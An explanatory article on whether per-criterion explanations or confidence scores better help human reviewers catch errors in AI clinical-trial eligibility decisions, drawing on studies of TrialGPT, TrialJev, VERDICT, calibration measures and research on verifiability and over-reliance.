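# Per-criterion explanations and confidence scores as aids to human checking of AI eligibility decisions

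## What a reviewer is given: a score or a reason for each criterion

An eligibility decision is a judgement about whether a case satisfies a written list of criteria, each of which can be checked separately. Hospitals make these decisions about patients for clinical trials, lenders about loan applications, and insurers about requests to pay for treatment. An inclusion criterion must hold for the case to qualify (the patient is at least 18 years old), and an exclusion criterion must not hold (the patient is pregnant). The lists tend to be long. *Applied Practice and Possible Leverage Points for Information Technology Support*, based on interviews with five people who run or carry out trial screening, reports 10 to 28 inclusion criteria per study and the same range for exclusion criteria.

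Checking a patient against such a list by hand takes about 10 minutes per trial for simple criteria and more than two hours for very complex ones, according to *Piloting an automated clinical trial eligibility surveillance and provider alert system*. Most of that time is spent reading. A database query can find patients by age or diagnosis code, but in one experiment on breast cancer trials cited in the same paper, 96% of the information on eligibility criteria appeared only in narrative text. Many trials also fail because they recruit too few patients. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that about 30% of randomised trials stop early and that poor recruitment accounts for 37% of those stoppages, or roughly one trial in nine.

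People also miss eligible patients. *Translating evidence into practice* (Syed, Hamidi and colleagues, 2026) compared a hospital's trial screener with a locally adapted version of TrialGPT, a trial-matching system built on a large language model. Of 11 patients experts judged eligible, the screener found 4 and the system found 9. The numbers are small, and the 55 patients compared came from those the system had already scored as possible matches, so the result is better evidence that hand screening misses eligible patients than of how many it misses.

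These systems make mistakes too, so a person still checks their output. Fang and colleagues leave the final recommendation, referral and enrolment to clinicians. Jin, Wang and colleagues, who introduced TrialGPT in *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (2024), hold that experts should always stay in the loop. In their small user study, the reviewer only had to answer "No" for a patient who was definitely ineligible and "Maybe" for one who deserved further investigation. A wrong "Maybe" wastes time, and somebody will probably notice it at the next stage, but quite possibly nobody will look again at a patient wrongly marked "No".

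### The same decision as a single number

In an invented example, a lung-cancer trial has six criteria. Two of them require a creatinine clearance (a measure of how fast the kidneys filter the blood) of at least 60 mL/min and no active brain metastases (tumours that have spread to the brain). The patient's record gives a clearance of 52 mL/min and contains nothing about the brain. The system returns "eligible, 0.82".

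"Eligible" is the overall verdict, the system's answer on the whole case. It is wrong because 52 is below 60. The 0.82 is a confidence score, a single number meant to estimate how likely the verdict is to be right.

A real system that produces this kind of output is TrialJev, which Ibrahim, Hamblin and Haibe-Kains (2026), in *TrialJev*, built to rank candidate trials for a patient. The model reads the patient note, the trial text and two possible answers, "eligible" and "excluded". It computes a raw score for each answer in one pass, without writing any text, and then converts the two raw scores into shares that add up to one:

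P(eligible) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

Here s₁ is the raw score for "eligible" and s₂ the raw score for "excluded". A gap of 1.5 between them gives 0.82. The formula has no term for the kidneys or the brain. The largest versions take about 178 milliseconds per patient-trial pair, and their verdicts were right for 81 to 82% of 6,975 pairs from 50 synthetic patients. Answering "eligible" every time would have been right for 56%. A reviewer should therefore expect nearly one verdict in five to be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that, in exchange for speed, the output neither identifies a failed criterion nor contains evidence. They warn against treating a low score as authority to exclude anyone.

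How a reviewer can use a score of 0.82 depends first on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. A well-calibrated system is right in about 80% of the cases it scores 0.8. Training a model to output a number between zero and one does not guarantee calibration. In the top confidence band of one TrialJev model, for instance, the average score was 0.98 but the accuracy was 0.94.

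Even if the calibration is perfect, eighteen of every hundred cases scored 0.82 have the wrong verdict, and the lung-cancer patient is one of the eighteen. The reviewer cannot tell this case from the eighty-two correct ones without opening the record and working through all six criteria. A good score can help decide which cases deserve that effort. Using a score to choose which cases a person reviews and which the system settles is called routing. Ibrahim and colleagues have something close to this in mind. Their scorer ranks the candidates, and a clinician or a slower explanatory model examines the shortlisted and uncertain ones.

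### The same decision criterion by criterion

The other form of output is a per-criterion explanation. For each criterion it gives a verdict, a reason and, where there is one, a supporting passage, which is the text in the record that the system cites. TrialGPT is the best-documented example. Jin and colleagues number the sentences of the patient note and query the language model (GPT-4 in their main experiments) twice for each patient and trial, once with all the inclusion criteria and once with all the exclusion criteria. For every criterion the model produces, in this order:

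1. a short explanation of how the patient's record bears on the criterion;
2. the numbers of the relevant sentences in the note;
3. one of four labels.

The model writes its explanation first so that it can draw on that reasoning when it picks the sentences and the label. The label may still not follow from the reasoning, and an explanation is called faithful only if the reasons it states are the ones that produced the decision.

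For an inclusion criterion, the labels are "included", "not included", "not enough information" and "not applicable". For an exclusion criterion, the first two become "excluded" and "not excluded". Jin and colleagues use separate sets because trial protocols word exclusion criteria loosely. To exclude pregnant patients, one protocol lists "Pregnancy", another "The patient should not be pregnant", and a third "Pregnant patients will be excluded". Under a yes-or-no label, a patient who is not pregnant would fail "Pregnancy" but satisfy "The patient should not be pregnant". "Excluded" and "not excluded" avoid this confusion because they state the consequence for the patient. In neutral terms, the four criterion verdicts are met, not met, not enough information and not applicable. "Not excluded" means that an exclusion criterion is not met, so that criterion does not rule the patient out.

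In this form the output for the lung-cancer patient might look as follows.

| Criterion | Type | Verdict | Reason | Supporting passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18 or over | Inclusion | Met | The patient is an adult. | "64-year-old man" |
| Non-small-cell lung cancer confirmed by biopsy | Inclusion | Met | The biopsy found adenocarcinoma, a type of non-small-cell cancer. | "Lung biopsy: adenocarcinoma" |
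| Able to walk and care for himself | Inclusion | Met | The patient lives independently. | "Walks daily, manages at home without help" |
| Creatinine clearance at least 60 mL/min | Inclusion | Met | Kidney function is adequate for the trial. | "Creatinine clearance 52 mL/min" |
| Active brain metastases | Exclusion | Not excluded | There is no indication of brain metastases. | None |
| Earlier drug treatment for this cancer | Exclusion | Not excluded | The patient has had no drug treatment. | "No previous systemic therapy" |

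Two rows have different defects. In the clearance row, the verdict is false, and the evidence against it is two columns away. A reviewer can find the mistake by comparing 52 with 60, without medical judgement or any other page of the record. But the reason reads smoothly, and a reviewer who stops there will miss the mistake.

The brain row is harder to check. "Not excluded" may be true, but the row gives no evidence for it. Lung cancer often spreads to the brain, and an empty record may only mean that nobody has ordered a scan, so "not enough information" would have been the more careful verdict. The empty cell gives the reviewer some warning, but confirming that the record contains nothing on the subject means searching all of it, which is the work the table was supposed to save. TrialGPT made this kind of mistake. Experts found about 87% of its criterion verdicts correct, but on exclusion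 criteria it tended to confuse "not excluded" with the labels for missing information and for criteria that do not apply.

### From six verdicts back to one answer

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) points out that TrialGPT's matching step labels each criterion but does not output a yes or no for the patient, so someone has to choose a rule for combining the labels. Any such rule also determines how to treat a criterion that the patient's record does not address. The paper tested four rules. Under the strictest-sounding one, a patient was eligible only if every inclusion criterion was labelled "included", so missing information on an inclusion criterion counted against the patient. Under the most permissive, a patient was eligible unless some inclusion criterion was labelled "not included" or some exclusion criterion "excluded", so missing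 information counted in the patient's favour. The third rule went by a majority of criteria, and the fourth applied a cutoff to the score from TrialGPT's own formula. The permissive rule performed best on the development data.

The choice of rule affects the result for the lung-cancer patient. With the clearance row corrected to "not met", the strict and permissive rules both return "ineligible", but a majority count still returns "eligible" because five of the six rows favour the patient. Correcting only the brain row changes nothing under any of the three rules. The strict rule ignores exclusion criteria, and the permissive rule does not count missing information against the patient.

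TrialGPT's formula for ranking trials behaves similarly. It starts with the share of applicable inclusion criteria that the patient meets, subtracts one point if any inclusion criterion is unmet, and subtracts another if any exclusion criterion is met. It then adds two ratings from the language model, one for the trial's relevance to the patient (at most 1) and one for the patient's eligibility (between −1 and 1). The maximum is 3. Without the two ratings, the table above scores 4/4 = 1. Correcting the clearance row lowers the score to 3/4 − 1 = −0.25, a large and appropriate drop, but correcting only the brain row leaves it at 1. An unanswered exclusion criterion does not lower the score, so a reviewer who sees only the total cannot know that one exists.

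A system can produce reasons internally and still give the reviewer only a number. Syed and colleagues kept TrialGPT's scoring, classified patients by the total score and counted 2 or more as a match. One of their system's three false matches was a patient whose heart condition had recently worsened, which the trial's safety criteria ruled out. A total of 2 or more does not reveal the heart problem. The total measures how well the patient fits the trial and cannot be read directly as the chance that the match is correct, so it is not a confidence score either.

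Other designs show the reviewer more. In *Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching*, Leach, Klusty and colleagues (2025) deliberately go beyond a yes-or-no label and give a human reviewer a structured assessment with its reasoning. TrialGPT 2.0, the successor system that Fang and colleagues describe, returns a fit score, a confidence estimate and a structured explanation, with separate places for reasons in favour, reasons against and missing information. A hospital can therefore show both a number and reasons, but it still has to decide what the reviewer will spend time reading. A study of a combined display cannot by itself show which part was responsible for the result.

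### Catching errors is different from trusting the system

The question is whether the form of output changes how many of the system's errors reviewers catch and how long they take. A reviewer catches an error when the system's overall verdict is wrong and the reviewer's final decision is right. A fair test would give two groups of reviewers the same cases with the same wrong verdicts, showing one group "eligible, 0.82" and the other the table. It would also count the correct verdicts that reviewers overturn, because a reviewer who rejects every verdict catches every error but also overturns every correct verdict.

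The comparison should include time, because a reviewer could simply read the record instead of the table. Six rows are quick to read, but a trial with 28 inclusion and 28 exclusion criteria would produce 56, and a reviewer short of time may skim them. Jin and colleagues found that doctors screened faster with TrialGPT's output than without it, but that result doesn't show how a score alone would have compared.

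Whether reviewers trust the output is a separate question. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) follows an established definition in which trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour that an observer can record. Either can occur without the other. For example, a coordinator with forty records to get through may accept a system's answers while doubting them. More reliance is also not necessarily better. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and concludes that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. For eligibility work, it is more useful to define over-reliance more strictly, as accepting a wrong answer when the reviewer could have done better alone. This definition excludes cases where the record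 is so poor that no reviewer could have found the right answer.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, define verification as determining whether a candidate answer is correct, and argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they make verification possible. A reviewer can verify an answer by comparing the patient's clearance of 52 with the threshold of 60. Deciding that the system is probably right about this patient because it has a good record is a judgement about the source, and the reviewer would reach it whether the clearance were 52 or 72.

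Developers often measure whether reviewers like a system, which is easier than measuring how many errors they catch. When Fang and colleagues surveyed clinical reviewers on TrialGPT 2.0, 85 of the 104 ratings were 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. These ratings are useful before installing the system, since people avoid tools they dislike, but they don't measure how many wrong verdicts those reviewers would notice. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, participants who trusted the AI more followed its recommendations more often, which can help or hurt depending on whether the recommendation is right.

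People can even catch fewer errors with the designs they prefer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment on food choices with a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion with a simple explanation, while others used designs meant to make them think harder about the suggestion. When the AI was wrong about the source of carbohydrate, people given simple explanations found the right answer in 8 to 9% of cases, compared with 26 to 29% for those using the more demanding designs. Across the experiment, people did best on the AI's mistakes in the conditions they trusted and preferred least. This was a single low-stakes task, very different from cancer care, and it doesn't show that screeners need an unpleasant interface. But it is enough reason to measure errors caught separately from satisfaction.

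## When an explanation makes a decision easier to check

Researchers had expected that people who saw an AI system's reasons would know better when to overrule it. Most experiments found no such improvement, and in some of them explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers. Fok and Weld argue that this happened because most of the explanations described how the system reached its answer, which does little to help a person check whether the answer is correct. They therefore tie an explanation's value to whether it helps people verify the answer.

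Researchers look for complementary performance, meaning that the person and the system together do better than either would alone. This is a demanding standard. If a system is right 90% of the time and a doctor 80%, a doctor who accepts every answer scores 90%, no better than the system alone. To do better, she has to recognize and correct some of the system's wrong answers.

Their main example is a maze, where the system answers yes or no to whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Given only a "yes", a person can either accept it blindly or solve the maze herself. If the system also draws its path, she can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. She then accepts the answers with good paths and solves only the mazes where the path is bad. This can work even when the system is less accurate than she is, because spotting a bad path takes her little effort.

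Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving them, but a proposed solution is quick to check. One example is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. The finished colouring is a certificate, meaning evidence that makes the answer easy to confirm. The drawn path is a certificate for the maze, and the time needed to check it grows only with its length.

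A valid path proves that the maze has a solution, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has none. In a variant with three exits, the system has to say which exit is closest, and it draws the path to the one it picks. A person can confirm that this path is valid, but she learns nothing about the other two exits. Fok and Weld conjecture that this explanation would not produce complementary performance, but that drawing the shortest path to each of the three exits would.

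As evidence, they sort 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation enabled verification and whether complementary performance followed. In 21, neither happened. In five, both did: trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two multiple-choice tasks with interactive explanations. In the remaining three, people achieved complementary performance with explanations that did not enable verification, but they also achieved it with only the recommendation and a confidence score, so it is unclear whether the explanations added anything.

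No row contradicts the theory, but this is weaker support than it may seem, because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations enabled verification, and the results were already public. The type of explanation is also confounded with the type of task. In 17 of the 21 negative rows, the explanation was feature importance, which shows the inputs that weighed most in the system's answer. Several of those tasks asked people to predict something uncertain, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, and no explanation could have verified such an answer at the time. None of the 29 rows involves screening patients against a list of criteria.

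### What it takes to confirm "eligible" and "ineligible"

Fok and Weld count loan decisions among the tasks that may have no verifiable answer. That seems right if the question is whether a borrower will repay, but much less so if it is whether her income exceeds a written minimum. Eligibility decisions are mostly of the latter sort, which makes them good candidates for verification. How much work it takes depends on the verdict. In the simplest case, with I for inclusion criteria and E for exclusion criteria, the rule is:

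eligible = I₁ and I₂ and … and Iₘ and not E₁ and … and not Eₙ

A reviewer can confirm an "ineligible" decision by finding one criterion that the patient truly fails, but confirming "eligible" requires checking every criterion. The lung-cancer patient has a creatinine clearance of 52 against a minimum of 60, so the reviewer can stop there without reading the other five rows. If the clearance had been 72, the reviewer would have had to confirm all six rows, and the missing evidence about the brain would have left the answer in doubt.

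As with the maze, a wrong explanation doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. Suppose a system calls a patient ineligible because it has misread a clearance of 82 as 52. A reviewer who notices the error knows that the stated reason is wrong, but the patient may still fail another criterion. Fok and Weld warn that people may reject a correct answer because its explanation is wrong, and that even those who avoid this mistake still have to solve the problem from scratch. A per-criterion table makes that easier because the reviewer already has the verdicts and passages for the other criteria.

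In practice, most verdicts are quick to confirm. When Syed and colleagues ran their system on 149 patients, it classified 137 as ineligible and only 12 as eligible. A hospital could have someone read the full tables for those 12. Checking the other 137 would take one row each, provided the failure reported in that row is real.

The prompts in *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs* (2024) require a true-or-false answer on each inclusion criterion. "False" can mean either that the patient doesn't meet the criterion or that the record doesn't contain enough information to tell. A reviewer checking a "false" answer may therefore find no evidence in the record that the patient fails the criterion.

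### Numbers, absences and judgements

A quoted number is the easiest thing to check. Fok and Weld contrast two explanations that both highlight a piece of text. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source naming Ulm settles where Einstein was born. But a highlighted sentence praising a film's special effects doesn't settle whether the review is positive, because the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The clearance row is like the Einstein question, because the quoted text is enough to check the answer.

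Even there, the quotation confirms only that somebody recorded a value of 52. It doesn't rule out a newer result of 64 elsewhere in the record. Dates often matter. In the four groups of trials that *ClinicalTrials.gov as a Data Source for Semi-Automated Point-Of-Care Trial Eligibility Screening* examined, between 32% and 78% of trials had at least one criterion with a time restriction. So even a verdict supported by a good passage often depends on an unstated assumption that nothing later in the record contradicts it.

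With a criterion such as "no history of stroke", the whole verdict is a claim that the record contains no sign of one. Unless a doctor wrote "no previous stroke", there is nothing to quote, and the reviewer has to search the whole record, as with the brain criterion. When three physicians checked a sample of TrialGPT's output for Jin and colleagues, every "excluded" label was right, but accuracy across all exclusion criteria was 85.9%. An "excluded" label requires some sign of the excluding condition, whereas "not excluded", one of the labels the system tended to confuse, may rest on the lack of any.

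A system can at least make such gaps visible. VERDICT, the matching system introduced in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, marks each criterion as observed, imputed or unresolved. A criterion is observed if evidence in the record determines it, imputed if a stated policy supplies a default (for example, that patients have no brain metastases unless a doctor mentions them), and unresolved if neither applies. VERDICT still labels a patient eligible if favourable answers to the unresolved criteria would make the patient eligible, but it lists those answers as assumptions. If the clearance is 72, the record doesn't mention the brain and no default applies, the output would amount to "eligible, assuming no active brain metastases". Nobody has verified this assumption, but the reviewer knows to ask the doctor about it.

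The alternative is to make the same assumption without listing it. In *Exploring the feasibility of using real-world data*, a simulation of an Alzheimer's trial, the researchers could not evaluate 11 of the trial's 36 criteria from their patient database, so they treated every patient as meeting them. One example is a criterion requiring a brain image with no sign of focal disease that could explain the dementia. This may be acceptable in a simulation, but a screener who did the same would pass patients on criteria nobody had checked.

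Criteria that call for judgement fall between numbers and absences in how easy they are to check. "Adequate organ function" is easy to check if the protocol lists thresholds. If the protocol leaves the matter to the doctor, a cited passage gives the reviewer the facts, but she still has to decide whether they meet the criterion. The Alzheimer's trial accepted abnormal laboratory values if the investigator judged them not clinically significant, and no quotation can settle that judgement. A milder example from the lung-cancer table is "Able to walk and care for himself". The passage "Manages at home without help" supports the verdict, but a note about two recent falls might change a careful reader's mind. Such criteria are common. *Leveraging the EHR4CR platform to support patient inclusion in academic studies* cites an analysis of 1,000 randomly chosen criteria in which 36.8% were incomprehensible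 or required clinical judgement or additional information.

### Twenty criteria, each judged correctly 97% of the time

Small error rates add up over a long list. Suppose a trial has 20 criteria, the system judges each correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent of one another. These figures are illustrative but not far-fetched. The seven trials in *Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Trial Criteria Conversion* had between 6 and 25 criteria, and *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* describes a system called RECTIFIER that was 97.9% to 100% accurate on each of 13 criteria in a heart-failure trial. The chance that all 20 verdicts are right is

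0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

Now a reviewer reads the table. Suppose half of the errors show in the cited passage, as the clearance error does, and she catches 80% of those. She then catches 40% of all errors, so the error rate per criterion falls from 3% to 1.8%:

0.982²⁰ ≈ 0.70

Over 100 patients, the system makes 2,000 criterion verdicts, about 60 of them wrong. The reviewer corrects 24 and leaves 36. She could have seen six of those 36 errors in the table but overlooked them. Reading the table more closely would not reveal the other 30, because the evidence against them is outside the cited passages or doesn't exist yet. They include findings assumed absent because the record doesn't mention them, out-of-date results, and judgements a specialist would have disagreed with.

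Changing the assumptions shows which of them matter most.

| Assumption about the review | Chance that all 20 verdicts are right |
|---|---|
| No review | 54% |
| Half of errors visible, reviewer catches 80% of those | 70% |
| Half of errors visible, reviewer catches all of those | 74% |
| 80% of errors visible, reviewer catches 80% of those | 80% |
| Half visible, 80% caught, but reviewer also spoils 1% of correct verdicts | 57% |

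In the table, making the reader perfectly attentive adds only four percentage points, while making the system expose more of its errors adds ten. The last row is perhaps the most worrying. Correct verdicts so outnumber wrong ones that overturning just one in a hundred correct verdicts creates about 19 new errors, which nearly cancels the 24 corrections.

The overall verdict can be right even if some of the 20 criterion verdicts are wrong. For example, a patient who fails three criteria remains ineligible if the system misjudges one of them. When a single failure excludes a patient, the system misjudges eligible patients far more often than ineligible ones. An eligible patient passes only if all 20 verdicts are right, so before review the system would wrongly reject 46% of eligible patients. A patient who fails exactly one criterion passes only if the system misjudges that criterion and no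 other, which happens in 0.03 × 0.97¹⁹, or about 1.7%, of such cases. On these assumptions, the table is most useful for finding patients whom the system has wrongly rejected. This takes little effort because the reviewer can start with the one or two rows marked as failing.

Real errors are not independent. In *The potential of Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) to analyse medical notes*, GPT-4 judged all four criteria correctly in 36 of 48 responses, or 75%. Leaving out one criterion, whether the document was an admission note, raised this to 43 of 48, or 90%. Errors that cluster on one criterion are easier to manage, because a hospital that knows which criterion is weak can have someone check it every time. Errors may also cluster in patients with poor records, in which case more than 54% of the tables would be entirely correct and the rest would contain more errors on average.

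The weakest assumption is that half of the errors are visible, and it may not become safer as models improve. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a rater can tell right answers from wrong ones after reading a model's justification. The measure weights right and wrong answers equally, so a rater who accepts everything scores badly no matter how accurate the model is. Across seven models and five sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions, scores tended to be lower for the more accurate models, mainly because raters found their wrong answers harder to catch. The raters in these comparisons were language models, which agreed only moderately with human raters. Even if the pattern holds for eligibility decisions, a more accurate model is probably still the better choice, because at 99% accuracy per criterion, all 20 verdicts would be right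 in 82% of cases without any review. But a reader of the table might not be able to see the remaining errors.

### Whether the reviewer bothers to check

A reviewer can catch a visible error only if she compares 52 with 60. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe over-reliance as closer to a choice than to the cognitive bias or misplaced trust that earlier researchers had often blamed. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking the answer or doing the task themselves against what they gain by being right. Accepting the system's answer takes no effort, so if reading the explanation is as much work as doing the task, people will often skip it.

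They tested this in five maze studies with a total of 731 online participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the correct one 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the answer, while others also saw the proposed path highlighted on the maze. The highlighted path made people less likely to accept wrong answers in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), but made no clear difference in the small and medium ones. Written directions for the same path ("left, up, right") worked no better than the answer alone at any size. In a small exploratory study, the display turned the path blue after it had crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

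By analogy, a table should help most when the record is long and the rows are short. If a patient's whole history fits on one page, the reviewer may as well read the page. The form of the row should matter too. A row that prints "52" next to "minimum 60" is like the highlighted path, while a paragraph on why kidney function is adequate for the trial is like the written directions. A few lines of ordinary code could compare the two numbers and colour the row, much like the blue path, but code that simple would not work for the brain criterion.

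The mazes were a favourable case, however, because Vasconcelos and colleagues made sure that every wrong answer came with a path that visibly crossed a wall. Nothing in the brain row would reveal an error so plainly. Their results therefore apply only to errors that are visible in the table. The participants were also playing a low-stakes game, whereas a screener has more reason to care about a mistake but also has other patients waiting.

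### The case against splitting the decision

The simplest objection to a per-criterion table is that it takes time to read. At 30 seconds a row, 20 criteria take ten minutes, about as long as checking a patient by hand for a trial with simple criteria. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper, goes further and claims that explanations demonstrably overload readers and impair their judgement. It proposes that ordinary users should rely on outputs verified by qualified experts, but this doesn't help trial screeners, because they are the experts doing the verifying.

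A small study by Zhu and colleagues gives the objection some support. Nineteen undergraduates judged whether answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. With about 150 judgements in each condition, the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. These students could solve many of the problems themselves, so the justification may have added little to what they could work out.

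A table may also lead reviewers to spread their attention badly. "Age 18 or over" takes up as much room as the clearance criterion, though a system will seldom get it wrong, and after confirming fifteen easy rows a reviewer may read the sixteenth less closely. This is conjecture, but it suggests showing the important rows first. VERDICT computes "pivotal conditions", a smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision. Once the clearance row is corrected for the lung-cancer patient, that set contains only the clearance. The method is less useful when the verdict is "eligible", because failing any one criterion would reverse it. If every criterion is weighted equally, as in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, the system could just as well pick out the patient's age.

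The system can also combine the criteria wrongly. For example, a protocol might require a clearance of at least 60, or at least 45 for patients who will not receive cisplatin, a drug that is hard on the kidneys. If the system treats these alternatives as two requirements, every row can be correct and the overall verdict still wrong. A reviewer who checks every row of a flat table therefore still needs to check the rule that joins them. Conditional criteria are fairly common. *ClinicalTrials.gov as a Data Source for Semi-Automated Point-Of-Care Trial Eligibility Screening* found criteria that applied only to a sub-population in 12% of cataract trials and 42% of trials of the cancer drug Gleevec. *Computational Framework for Structuring and Analyzing Clinical Trial Criteria* describes criteria in three trials that depend on one another in several stages.

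VERDICT avoids one source of these errors. A language model translates the trial's criteria and the patient's record into logical statements, and a solver derives the verdict from them. A solver is a program that works out whether such statements can all be true together. It applies the same rule every time, but the translation can still be wrong. *Scaling Clinical Trial Matching Using Large Language Models* (2023) notes that some subtleties of wording are hard to capture completely in a logical formula. Still, an expert could check the translation of the trial's criteria once and reuse it for every patient, which is much less work than checking how the rows combine each time.

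The hardest problem to fix is that checking each criterion separately can encourage an overly literal reading. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (2025) reports that requiring a match on every criterion often excludes patients who may still be eligible under fewer, more practical constraints. It cites a study that got better matches by giving important criteria more weight. Suppose a patient's clearance is 59 because he was dehydrated when tested. "Not met" is correct and any reviewer can verify it, but an experienced coordinator would repeat the test. A reviewer who checks one row at a time may never consider the patient as a whole. A confidence score wouldn't prompt her to do so either, but a conscientious reviewer who has only a score must go back to the record, where she might notice the dehydration.

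### Where the theory itself falls short

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, approach the question through decision theory. They imagine an ideal reasoner who has the full record and the system's answer. An explanation that the system derives from those two things can't tell this reasoner anything new:

R(record, answer, explanation) = R(record, answer)

R is the best average result anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. People sometimes benefit from explanations, but only because they don't extract everything from the record on their own. This fits well with the account based on the effort of checking. A table of criteria is useful only because readers have limited time and attention.

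Guo and colleagues nevertheless reject verifiability as a general test. They argue that information can help without directly revealing anything about the case, by prompting people to use what they already know. For instance, a warning that the system often misreads kidney results doesn't help verify anything about this patient, but it may lead the reviewer to check the laboratory report. They also reanalyse an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by about 7, though neither lets anyone verify that a review is fake. Fok and Weld list the same experiment as a failure because people with explanations did not outperform the AI, so the two sides are partly measuring different things. A hospital that must have a human reviewer anyway might value an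 improvement in the reviewer's accuracy even if the reviewer does not outperform the AI.

Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions, and they accept that explanations can be useful for debugging a system, for audits, or for learning over time how the system behaves. For a single decision, they consider verifiability more important than faithfulness. They also note that verification requires a person who knows enough to recognise a correct answer and is willing to check, and that it has limited value where chance partly determines the outcome.

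They don't require complete verification, either, and argue that a maze path missing its last tenth could still save enough effort to be useful. Similarly, a lung-cancer table with five sound rows and a clearly marked gap for the brain would leave the reviewer one thing to search for instead of six.

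## What a confidence score can tell a reviewer

A table of criteria helps a reviewer find errors in a case she has already opened. With a thousand cases waiting, she also has to decide which ones to open, and the tables don't help with that unless she reads them all. A confidence score can help her choose if the system's wrong verdicts tend to get lower scores than its right ones. How reliably they do depends partly on where the score comes from.

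### Where the number comes from

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers can use the probability of the token that carries the answer as a confidence score. If the model puts 0.82 on "eligible" and 0.18 on "excluded", the confidence is 0.82. This takes almost no extra computation, but some companies don't give customers access to the probabilities. The method also works better when the model answers in one word than when it reasons first. After writing "kidney function is adequate", a model will probably give "met" a probability near one, even if the patient's kidneys are failing.

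Developers can instead prompt the model to state a number, say from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the stated number is itself generated text and may not match the token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that combines the two. The model's confidence statement begins with "0.", and the researchers read the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow. If the model puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 9, weighting the midpoint of each digit's range by its probability gives 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.89.

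Another option is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and count how often the answers agree. Eight "eligible" answers out of ten give a score of 0.8. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, and they reveal only errors that vary from run to run. The model might misread the lung-cancer patient's clearance in some runs and not in others. But if it consistently treats an unmentioned condition as absent, the patient will pass the brain criterion in all ten runs.

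Each method has many variants, and *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tests 27 of them on medical consultations. Studies reach different conclusions about which kind is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which one ranks first can change with how researchers compare them, even when the model's answers stay the same. A hospital therefore has to test a score on its own cases.

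### Calibration and ranking

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the cases into bands by confidence, compare the average confidence in each band with the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more cases:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is one band, |Bₘ| is the number of cases in it, and n is the total number of cases. An invented set of 200 cases shows the calculation.

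| Confidence band | Cases | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 60 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| All | 200 | 0.88 | 0.84 | | **0.060** |

The system is overconfident in the upper two bands and underconfident in the lowest, but ECE does not distinguish between the two. A system that always states 0.90 confidence and is always right has an ECE of 0.10.

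A reviewer choosing which cases to open needs scores with good discrimination, meaning that they rank right answers above wrong ones. If this system had scored all 200 cases 0.84, its ECE would have been zero, but the scores would not have helped a reviewer choose between cases. Researchers usually measure discrimination by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

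Eligibility studies often use AUROC slightly differently, to measure how well a score ranks eligible cases above ineligible ones. By this measure, Ibrahim and colleagues found almost no difference between one of their large TrialJev models (0.885) and a variant that reads the probabilities of the letters A and B (0.884). But the variant had a lower ECE, 0.028 compared with 0.089 for the TrialJev model.

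Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores, before they are converted to probabilities, by a constant chosen on cases with known answers. With a constant of 2, the lung-cancer patient's 0.82 becomes 0.68. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) notes that this improves calibration but not discrimination. The confidence scores move closer together or further apart, but the cases stay in the same order.

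### How well the scores track accuracy

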